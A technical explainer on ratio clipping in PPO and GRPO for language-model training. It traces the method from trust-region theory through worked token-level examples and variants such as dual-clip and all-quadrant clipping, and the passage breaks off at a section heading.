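# Clipping in PPO and GRPO: its intended purpose and its side effects on the learned policy

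## What problem was clipping meant to solve?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are the reinforcement learning algorithms that developers most often use to train language models. Researchers at OpenAI published PPO in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, derived GRPO from it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. In each training round, the model writes a batch of responses, a scoring system rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Both algorithms use a safeguard called clipping. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio within a round, commonly 20 percent, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

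PPO was designed to allow many training steps on one batch of data without ruining the model. The reasons this is risky, and the reasons a limit on ratios looked like a remedy, go back to theory from 2002.

### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and collects a reward. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model itself, which gives each possible next token $a$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. In the setup used by *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model samples tokens until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, and only then receives a single numerical reward for the whole response.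 The goal of training is to raise the expected reward.

The reward usually comes from either a trained model or a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate network, the reward model, typically on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and then use its score as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for instance by comparing the final answer to a math problem with the known solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made RLVR prominent by training reasoning models with GRPO. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several replications, most of which use GRPO with rewards for accuracy and sometimes for format or length.

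A raw reward means little by itself, because a score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. The algorithms therefore work with the advantage: the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the expected reward from $s$ overall. A positive advantage means that training should reinforce the token, a negative one that it should suppress it. The policy gradient turns this into a direction for the parameters:

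$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient of the log-probability points towards parameters that make the sampled token more likely. The size of the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ scales the update, and its sign determines whether the update raises or lowers the token's probability. The average is over the tokens in the batch.

The rest of this report uses two measures of probability distributions. Entropy, $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, measures how spread out a distribution is. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.69 when each has a probability of 50 percent, and about 0.06 when the split is 99 to 1. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$, and is zero when they are identical. Moving the two tokens from 50–50 to 60–40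 gives a KL divergence of about 0.02, which is a typical size for this subject.

### Several steps on one batch

A standard policy gradient method takes one step on a batch and then discards it. This is wasteful for a language model, because each batch requires generating thousands of long responses. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues wanted to use each batch many times. On their robotics tasks, they made ten passes over 2,048 timesteps in minibatches of 64, which is 320 gradient steps per batch if one simulator supplies the data.

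After the first of those steps, the current policy no longer matches the old policy, the frozen copy that generated the batch. The data are now off-policy, meaning they come from a different distribution than the one being trained, but the gradient formula above assumes the two are the same. Schulman and colleagues wrote that repeated steps on the plain objective are not well justified and in practice often lead to destructively large updates. The updates can grow this large because every pass pushes up the probability of a token with a positive advantage, however likely the token has already become.

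Off-policy data have a second cause in current language-model training. Yao and colleagues point out that the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them differ slightly in their arithmetic, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token before any gradient step.

Importance sampling is the textbook correction. It weights each sampled action by the probability ratio between the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

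$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If a token had probability 0.2 under the old policy and has 0.3 now, its ratio is 1.5, and it counts one and a half times, because the current model would write it that much more often than the batch suggests. In expectation the old probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,A(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

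This is exact for a single choice. But a response is a chain of choices, and its exact weight is the product of all their ratios, which can become very large or very small. In a response of 1,000 tokens, if every ratio is 1.01, the weight is about 21,000, and if every ratio is 0.99, it is about 0.00004. A few responses would then dominate the batch.

Practical algorithms therefore use a surrogate objective, a stand-in for expected reward that one can compute on old data. It weights each token's advantage by that token's own ratio and leaves the product out:

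$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t\right]$$

This keeps the variance down but introduces an error. The surrogate corrects for what the current policy would do in the states in the batch, but not for the different states it would reach. For example, if the model has learnt to open its proofs in another way, the batch holds few texts that begin like that. The error is small near the old policy, but further away the surrogate can rise while real performance falls. Clipping is a rough way to limit how far the optimiser moves the policy before it collects new data.

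### From mixtures to a trust region

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early answer with a method that they named conservative policy iteration. The greedy methods of the time estimated the value of every action and jumped straight to a new policy $\pi'$ that picked the best-looking ones. With imperfect estimates, such a jump can make the policy considerably worse. Kakade and Langford moved only part of the way:

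$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s)$$

Their surrogate is the policy advantage $\mathbb{A}$: the average advantage of the actions that $\pi'$ would choose, in the states that the old policy visits. Write $\eta$ for a policy's expected discounted reward, $\gamma$ for the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and $m$ for the largest expected advantage, positive or negative, that $\pi'$ has in any state. They proved that

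$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma m}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

The gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while for small $\alpha$ the penalty grows roughly with $\alpha^2$. When the new policy first departs from the old one, it is in a state that the old policy would also have reached, so the estimate holds. Only later departures happen in unfamiliar states, so the error requires at least two departures, which has a probability roughly proportional to $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small. A small enough step therefore always improves the policy if the policy advantage is positive. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, setting $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R_{\max}$ guarantees an improvement of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R_{\max}$.

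The PPO paper labels the ratio-weighted surrogate $L^{CPI}$ and credits it to Kakade and Langford. The credit is a little generous, since their paper contains no ratio of new to old probabilities. They estimate the policy advantage by sampling actions uniformly and weighting them by the difference between the two policies. The surrogate still keeps their idea of evaluating the new policy's actions in states visited by the old policy, which they proved works for small steps.

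Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, because one would have to keep every earlier network to compute the mixture. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), extended the result to any pair of stochastic policies by replacing $\alpha$ with a measured distance between them. Their surrogate is

$$L_{\text{old}}(\pi) = \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

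where $\rho_{\text{old}}(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which the old policy visits state $s$. At the old policy this function matches true performance both in value and in gradient. Away from it, the paper's improvement bound applies:

$$\eta(\pi) \ge L_{\text{old}}(\pi) - C\max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

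with $A_{\max}$ the largest advantage in absolute value. The right-hand side equals true performance at the old policy, where the divergence is zero. Any policy that raises the right-hand side must therefore be at least as good as the old one, and an algorithm that maximises it round after round never gets worse. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for RLVR and notes that it also holds with the two policies swapped inside the KL divergence.

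The constant is the weak spot. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, $C$ is 39,600, so a policy that moves by a KL divergence of 0.01 in its worst state would have to show a surrogate gain of almost 400 to compensate. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that steps under this penalty would be very small. In the algorithm that they actually ran, they replaced the penalty with a hard limit, and the worst state with an average over states:

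$$\max_\theta\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right] \le \delta$$

The PPO paper later wrote the TRPO problem in this form. The set of policies that satisfy the constraint is the trust region. The TRPO paper used $\delta = 0.01$ in all its experiments and supported the substitutions with empirical results. TRPO learned forward hopping and walking, while a method with a fixed penalty coefficient in place of the hard limit learned neither. On cart-pole balancing, the only task where checking the worst state was computationally feasible, the method with the worst-state limit learned somewhat more slowly, but the limit had a similar effect.

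So even TRPO only approximates the algorithm with the proof. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) closed part of this gap by bounding the worst-case loss in performance from a step inside the averaged region. Language models introduce a different gap. In *Fibration Policy Optimization*, Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) observe that training on responses effectively sets $\gamma = 1$, since the correctness of an answer often becomes clear only at its end. The constant then becomes infinite, and the guaranteed trust region shrinks to a single point, the old policy. The theory still supports staying close to the old policy but no longer gives a usable distance, and Li and colleagues treat the size of the region as a setting to tune.

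### What the PPO authors wanted from the clip

TRPO solves its constrained problem with second-order information: it approximates the curvature of the KL divergence, finds a step with the conjugate gradient method and then searches along that direction. The PPO paper objected that TRPO was "relatively complicated" and did not work with networks that contain random noise, such as dropout, or that share parameters between the policy and other components. PPO was meant to achieve TRPO's data efficiency and reliability with ordinary gradient steps and a few changed lines of code. Papers on language models, among them *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), usually present clipping instead as a way to save the computation that TRPO's second-order method requires. The TRPO paper reported that its procedure took only slightly more computation than the gradient itself,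 though for networks of tens of thousands of parameters.

Their main proposal was the clipped surrogate objective:

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\big(r_t\hat A_t,\ r_t^{\text{clip}}\hat A_t\big)\right],\qquad r_t^{\text{clip}}=\operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)$$

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ and replaces it with the nearer limit outside that interval. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" suggests $\epsilon = 0.2$ and explains that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio out of the interval. It describes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms as pessimistic, because a change in the ratio beyond the interval is ignored when it would improve the objective and counted when it would worsen it. At the old policy, every ratio is 1 and the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first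 order, so the first step on a batch is an ordinary policy gradient step.

The clipped objective is "pessimistic" in the sense that it is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, which follows from taking a minimum. The PPO paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that it is a lower bound on the policy's performance. TRPO's theory does bound true performance, but the PPO paper proves no equivalent result for clipping. It presents clipping as a heuristic that imitates TRPO's steady improvement, and whether clipping produces a trust region is still disputed.

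TRPO's theory had suggested a penalty on KL divergence, and "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested one as an alternative to clipping. The paper reports that a fixed coefficient $\beta$ was not enough, because no single value suits different problems or even different phases of one problem. The adaptive version measures the KL divergence from the old policy after each round, then halves $\beta$ if the divergence is less than two thirds of a target and doubles it if the divergence is more than one and a half times the target. The paper compares the variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each and a million timesteps per run. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

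| Objective | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No clip, no penalty | none | −0.39 |
| Clipped | ε = 0.1; 0.2; 0.3 | 0.76; 0.82; 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003; 0.01; 0.03 | 0.68; 0.74; 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3; 1; 3; 10 | 0.62; 0.71; 0.72; 0.69 |

The first row is strong evidence that taking many steps on one batch requires some restraint, although the score is negative only because of one task, the half-cheetah. The evidence for clipping over a penalty is much weaker. The best clipped setting scores 0.08 higher than the best adaptive penalty, but changing $\epsilon$ alone moves the clipped score by 0.12, and the table has no error bars. The policies were also small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, that produced continuous motor commands. A language model chooses from many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given point,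 and the 2017 experiments could not test how limiting the ratios works in that setting.

In the first round of the PPO paper's hopper task, the clipped objective peaked at a policy with a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the starting policy. That is about the divergence between 50–50 and 60–40 in the two-token example, and twice the limit used in the TRPO paper.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" does not list exploration among its reasons for the clip. It proposes a separate bonus for high entropy to keep the policy trying different actions, and uses that bonus with a small weight on Atari but not in the robotics comparison. Any effect of the clip on entropy is therefore a side effect relative to the original design.

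### What GRPO changes

PPO estimates the advantage at every token with a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. In language-model training this network is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, objects that the value model adds to the memory and computation needed, and that accurate values are hard to learn for every token when only the last one receives a reward.

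GRPO gets rid of the value model and compares responses with each other. For each question the old policy writes a group of $G$ responses, which receive rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward relative to the group, with $\bar R$ for the group's mean reward and $\sigma_R$ for the standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

In the basic version, every token of the response gets this value. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each token in a wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the group contributes no signal about the reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human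 Feedback* (2025), the change cuts the number of models held in memory from three to two, leaving the current policy and the reference policy.

The clip survives intact. With $r_{i,t}$ for the ratio of token $t$ in response $i$, GRPO gives each token the value

$$\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

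and maximises the average of these values, taken first over the tokens of each response and then over the $G$ responses.

The first term of GRPO's objective is PPO's objective with a different advantage, so the clip treats a token with a given ratio and advantage the same way in both algorithms.

In the original GRPO experiment, DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update before generating new ones. At that update the current policy still equals the old policy, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepTool* (2026) writes out the formula for this special case, and the clip drops out. Clipping therefore contributed little or nothing to the accuracy DeepSeekMath gained from GRPO, which rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH benchmark. Clipping starts to matter when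 trainers split a batch into several updates, or when the generating and training software compute different probabilities for the same response.

### The old policy and the reference policy

The clip and the last term of the GRPO objective both keep the trained model near an earlier version of itself, so they are easy to confuse, but each uses a different earlier version.

The clip measures distance from the old policy, which moves. It is a copy of the model from the start of the round, and the next round replaces it. The KL term measures distance from the reference policy, which is usually the model from before reinforcement learning began. RLHF practitioners had such a penalty before GRPO existed, and DeepSeekMath gives its purpose as limiting over-optimisation of the reward model: a policy that drifts far enough may find text that the reward model overrates. The customary PPO recipe subtracts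 $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts the penalty directly into the objective so that it does not complicate the advantages. GRPO estimates the divergence from the sampled token alone, as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

which is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

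The old policy and the reference policy are easy to confuse. In the 2017 comparison, clipping outperformed a KL penalty on distance from the old policy, so that result has no bearing on whether a penalty on distance from the reference policy is useful. *DeepTool* describes the clip as preventing excessive deviation from the reference policy, but the ratio compares the current policy with the old one.

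Trainers set the clip and the reference penalty independently. DeepSeekMath used a penalty coefficient of 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, used 0.001, and its training replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps the clip but omits the reference penalty.

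Without a reference penalty, no term in the objective limits how far the policy moves in total. If a token starts at a probability of 0.001 and gains 20 percent in every round, it never exceeds the usual clipping limit, yet after 37 rounds its probability is about 0.85. Clipping limits the change within each round, but a small bias in how it does this could still change the model substantially over hundreds or thousands of rounds.

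## What does the clip do inside one update?

For a single token, the clipped objective is simpler than its formula suggests. The sign of the advantage determines which of the two terms in the minimum can be the smaller one. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, use this to write the objective without the minimum:

$$\min\big(r\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A\big)=\begin{cases}\hat A\,\min(r,\,1+\epsilon) & \text{if }\hat A>0\\ \hat A\,\max(r,\,1-\epsilon) & \text{if }\hat A<0\end{cases}$$

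The clip applies only an upper threshold to tokens with a positive advantage and only a lower threshold to tokens with a negative advantage.

The paper also shows that for a GRPO group with right-or-wrong rewards, the objective equals the average clipped ratio in the correct responses minus the average in the wrong ones, all multiplied by $\sigma_R$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The difference between the two averages starts at zero and cannot exceed $1.2-0.8=0.4$ when $\epsilon=0.2$. In the earlier example with two correct answers out of eight, $\sigma_R$ is 0.43, so training on that batch cannot raise the objective above about 0.17. It can fall by much more than that, because the ratios in the wrong responses have no upper threshold.

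### Six cases

The optimiser follows the gradient of this objective. The old probability is a constant, so $\nabla_\theta r = r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and a token that has not passed its threshold contributes

$$r\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

to the gradient. Past the threshold the objective is flat and the token contributes nothing.

If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.30 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipping thresholds for its current probability are $0.8\times0.30=0.24$ and $1.2\times0.30=0.36$. The table gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ at three current probabilities. A positive factor raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

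| Current probability | Ratio | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 1.1 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| 0.45 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Two of the six entries are zero. Clip-high removes the gradient for a token with a positive advantage and a ratio above $1+\epsilon$. Clip-low removes the gradient for a token with a negative advantage and a ratio below $1-\epsilon$. In the other four cases, the clip does not affect the gradient.

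The clip removes the push on a token abruptly when the token's probability reaches its threshold. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of $\log\pi$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1-\pi$, so with an advantage of 1 the objective pushes that logit with a strength of $r(1-\pi)$. For the example token, this strength rises from 0.70 at the start to 0.77 just below a probability of 0.36, then drops to zero. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) reports that the gradient norm in PPO training also grows until the clip acts, whereas without the clip it would grow and then shrink. That fits the formula, since $r(1-\pi)=\pi(1-\pi)/\pi_{\text{old}}$ peaks at a probability of 0.5.

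The two thresholds, 0.8 and 1.2, are also not quite symmetric. Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a ratio describes a relative change, and the inverse of 0.8 is 1.25, not 1.2. A token whose probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.24 needs a 25 percent rise to return to 0.30, but a token with a positive advantage can rise only 20 percent before it loses its gradient. Schulman and colleagues tried clipping the logarithm of the ratio in their PPO experiments, which would allow symmetric limits, and found that it performed no better.

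### Why the objective takes a minimum

A simpler objective would multiply the advantage by the clipped ratio and leave out the minimum. It would have no gradient when the ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.2, whatever the sign of the advantage.

Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose the example token has an advantage of +1, but updates for other tokens have lowered its probability to 0.15. The unclipped term is 0.5 and the clipped term is 0.8. The minimum is 0.5, which still depends on the policy, so the gradient pushes the probability back up. The clipped term alone would be a constant 0.8, with no gradient to correct the drop. With an advantage of −1 and a probability of 0.45, the unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2, so the minimum is again the unclipped term, which has a gradient.

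If a token has an advantage of +1 and its probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.45, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is the constant 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. The clip removes a token's gradient only if the policy has already moved its probability in the direction given by its advantage, and the ratio of new to old probability differs from 1 by more than $\epsilon$.

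Wang, He and colleagues drew attention to this role of the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), and thought earlier papers had overlooked it. They also trained with the simpler objective, which performed very badly.

### The first step on a batch

The clip has no effect on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is still 1, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 gives the same first step as an $\epsilon$ of 0.2. Training that takes one step per batch, as in the original GRPO experiment, can therefore have clipping enabled without it ever affecting an update.

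This holds only if the trainer takes a single step per batch. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that making one pass over the data is not enough if the trainer splits the batch into minibatches and updates the model after each, because the policy has already changed by the second minibatch. Splitting a batch only to save memory is harmless if the trainer adds up the gradients and takes one step at the end.

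The trainer must also compute the old and new probabilities in exactly the same way. Mao and colleagues made one update per group of responses, but computed the old probabilities with the network in evaluation mode and the new ones in training mode. The two modes can give different numbers, as can separate software for sampling and training. In 1,057 of 434,000 steps (about 0.24 percent), at least one token had a ratio outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. This never happened in an earlier set of 55 runs.

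Even those 1,057 steps are an upper limit on how often the clip acted. The clip fraction should measure the share of tokens whose gradient the clip removes, but Mao and colleagues counted every token whose ratio was outside the interval, regardless of the sign of its advantage. In *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, Liu and Chen (2026) sorted the out-of-range tokens in their own training by sign, excluding those with an advantage of zero. About 45 percent were cases of clip-high or clip-low. The ratios of the other 55 percent had moved opposite to the direction their advantage favored, and the standard clip leaves the gradients of such tokens unchanged.

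### One token through four steps

From the second step on, the clip can remove a token's gradient. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports that tokens at points where the model is uncertain typically lose their gradients after the first on-policy update.

The following calculation takes the token with an old probability of 0.30 and an advantage of +1 through four gradient steps on one batch. For simplicity, only the token's own logit moves. With a learning rate of 0.15, the token's own term adds $0.15\,r(1-\pi)$ to that logit unless the clip removes the term. The other tokens in the batch share the model's parameters, so they also affect this logit, and the calculation assumes that they add 0.05 at every step.

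| Step | Probability before | Ratio before | Own push | Push from other tokens | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 1.00 | 0.105 | 0.05 | 0.334 |
| 2 | 0.334 | 1.11 | 0.111 | 0.05 | 0.370 |
| 3 | 0.370 | 1.23 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.382 |
| 4 | 0.382 | 1.27 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.394 |

At the second step, the ratio is still within the limit, so the token gets its full gradient and the step raises its probability past 0.36. The clip cannot prevent this overshoot because it depends on the ratio before the step, not after it. At the third and fourth steps, the token contributes no gradient, but its probability keeps rising because of the other tokens' gradients.

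Without the clip, the same four steps would raise the token's probability to 0.452, so the clip cuts the total rise by a bit more than a third. The ratio still ends at 1.31, above the clip threshold of 1.2. When the next round begins, 0.394 becomes the old probability, and the thresholds move to about 0.315 and 0.473.

A clipped token can also regain its gradient. If the other tokens' gradients had pushed its probability back below 0.36 at the third step, its own gradient would have returned at the fourth.

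### What can still move a clipped token

The token's own term in the objective does not pull its probability back from 0.394 to 0.36. That term is flat there, so its gradient is zero at a ratio of 1.31, just as it would be at a ratio of 3. A penalty on distance from the old policy would instead push back harder the further the policy had moved.

Wang and colleagues worked out when a clipped token drifts further. Write $g$ for the gradient of the whole objective and $\beta$ for the step size. To first order, one step changes the token's ratio to

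$$r_t(\theta+\beta g)\approx r_t(\theta)+\beta\,g\cdot\nabla_\theta r_t(\theta)$$

The clipped token contributes nothing to the gradient $g$, but the other tokens do, so the update can still move the clipped token's ratio. If $g\cdot\nabla_\theta r_t$ has the same sign as the token's advantage, any sufficiently small step along $g$ moves the ratio further outside the clip range. This happens easily when a batch contains many similar samples, because a parameter change that raises a token's probability in one context tends to raise it in similar contexts. Across a million samples from their benchmark tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the condition held in 25 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the task.

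Momentum has a similar effect, which the four-step calculation leaves out. Optimisers such as Adam follow a running average of recent gradients. With Adam's usual setting, this average keeps 90 percent of its previous value at each step. The token's gradients from the first two steps would therefore keep raising its probability at the third and fourth, after the clip has removed its gradient.

The resulting drift can be large. With $\epsilon=0.2$, Wang and colleagues saw ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports on a simulated four-legged robot trained with $\epsilon=0.1$, the best-performing setting for that task. The ratios should have stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, but they ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48 and spread further with more passes over each batch.

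Other tokens can also pull a clipped token back. In GRPO, all the responses in a group start from the same prompt, so if several open with the same word, that word has the same probability and ratio in each. In the earlier group with two correct answers, a token's advantage is 1.73 in a correct response and −0.58 in a wrong one. If both correct responses and two of the wrong ones open with the same word, and all four have the same length, then at a ratio of 1 the four copies add up to an upward push of $2\times1.73-2\times0.58=2.3$. Once the ratio reaches 1.21, the clip removes the gradients of the two correct copies but not those of the wrong ones. The sum becomes $-2\times0.58\times1.21=-1.4$, and the word's probability starts to fall. A word therefore has some protection against overshooting only if it also appears in wrong responses.

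### Negative advantages and high ratios

The clip does not limit the gradient from a token with a negative advantage whose probability has gone up. The gradient of the token's log-probability is multiplied by $r\hat A$, so the push to lower that probability grows in proportion to the ratio $r$.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token's ratio cannot exceed $1/\pi_{\text{old}}$. This limit is a tolerable 3.3 for the example token, but 1,000 for a token with an old probability of 0.001. The problem therefore concerns tokens that were unlikely when the old policy sampled them and have since become much more likely. The gradient's direction is correct, because the token's estimated advantage is negative and the policy has made it more probable. But a single sample may outweigh thousands of others, and its advantage estimate may be wrong.

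*Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) reported that such ratios destabilise training and placed an upper limit on the ratio for negative advantages. A few weeks later, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published a similar fix under the name dual-clip PPO. They trained an agent for the video game *Honor of Kings* on about 600,000 processor cores and 1,064 graphics cards. In a system of that size, much of the data comes from versions of the policy that differ considerably from the current one, so very high ratios can occur even before the first step on a batch. For negative advantages they changed the objective to

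$$\max\Big(\min\big(r\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A\big),\ c\,\hat A\Big),\qquad c>1$$

which is the same as $\hat A\min\big(\max(r,1-\epsilon),\,c\big)$. The objective can now fall no lower than $c\hat A$.

Liu and Chen argue that GRPO needs such a limit more than PPO does. With PPO's token-level estimates, a useful token seldom gets a strongly negative advantage, whereas GRPO's shared advantage counts sound steps in a failed solution as negative along with the faulty ones. If correct solutions contain the same steps, training may raise their probability at the same time. Liu and Chen's remedy, which they call ABC-GRPO, drops the minimum and clips the ratio on both sides for both signs of the advantage:

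$$\hat A\cdot\operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)$$

Their general version has four limits, all set to 0.2 in the main experiments. Putting the minimum back would undo the change, because the minimum always selects the unclipped term when a token has a negative advantage and a high ratio.

The table compares the three rules by the factor that multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. It uses $\epsilon=0.2$ and $c=3$, the value of $c$ that Liu and Chen used for dual-clip PPO.

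| Advantage | Ratio | PPO and GRPO | Dual-clip | All-quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

At a ratio of 5, the objective is −5.0 under PPO, −3.0 under dual-clip and −1.2 under Liu and Chen's method. Liu and Chen describe these values as updates, which is easy to misread. Their own derivation shows that the gradient is zero wherever a limit applies, so dual-clip and their method remove the correction altogether instead of making it smaller. A token that has become five times as likely despite a negative advantage then keeps that probability unless updates from other tokens change it.

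When all its limits are equal, the all-quadrant rule is the simpler objective that performed so badly for Wang and colleagues. Liu and Chen got the opposite result. They trained the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, with four optimiser passes over each batch. They then tested it on three sets of competition problems, sampling 64 answers per problem. Mean@64 is the average accuracy of those answers, and pass@64 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

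| Method | Mean@64 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 61.1 |
| GRPO | 34.5 | 59.4 |
| Dual-clip, c = 3 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| Limit added only for negative advantages | 37.7 | 67.2 |
| Limit added only for positive advantages | 32.6 | 61.9 |
| All-quadrant | 38.3 | 70.3 |

The two results may conflict less than they seem. Ratios above 4 were common on Wang and colleagues' tasks, so removing the corrective gradients could leave many samples stuck at those ratios. In Liu and Chen's training, only 0.215 percent of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, so the rule removed far fewer gradients.

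That small share makes the size of the improvement harder to explain. Liu and Chen attribute the improvement to removing the most extreme ratios, which reached about 40, and argue that a few suppressive updates of that size are enough to damage the policy. Their own comparisons fit this explanation poorly. Dual-clip with $c=3$ also removes the updates at ratios of 40, yet its mean@64 is no better than GRPO's. When they raised the upper limit for negative advantages from 1.2 to 1.3, which still excludes every extreme ratio, mean@64 fell from 38.3 to 33.7, slightly below GRPO with no limit. If the effect is real, it must come largely from tokens with ratios only slightly above 1.2. It may also be partly chance, since Liu and Chen report a single training seed and their significance tests do not measure variation between training runs.

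## Does clipping keep training stable, and is a trust region the reason?

The 2017 PPO experiments showed that taking many gradient steps on one batch requires some constraint on the policy update. But clipping was only one part of OpenAI's implementation, and later work found that other parts also had large effects.

It is also unclear why limiting policy updates helps. According to TRPO's theory, the surrogate objective is a reliable guide to the true reward only near the old policy. Limiting updates could also help simply because gradient estimates are noisy, and a large step in a wrong direction does more damage than a small one. If that is the main reason, a low learning rate might work as well as a trust region.

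Most of the controlled evidence comes from simulated robots, because the networks that control them are small enough for researchers to train hundreds. The evidence from language models is more limited, and its most striking result comes from a single run.

### Clipping or the rest of the code?

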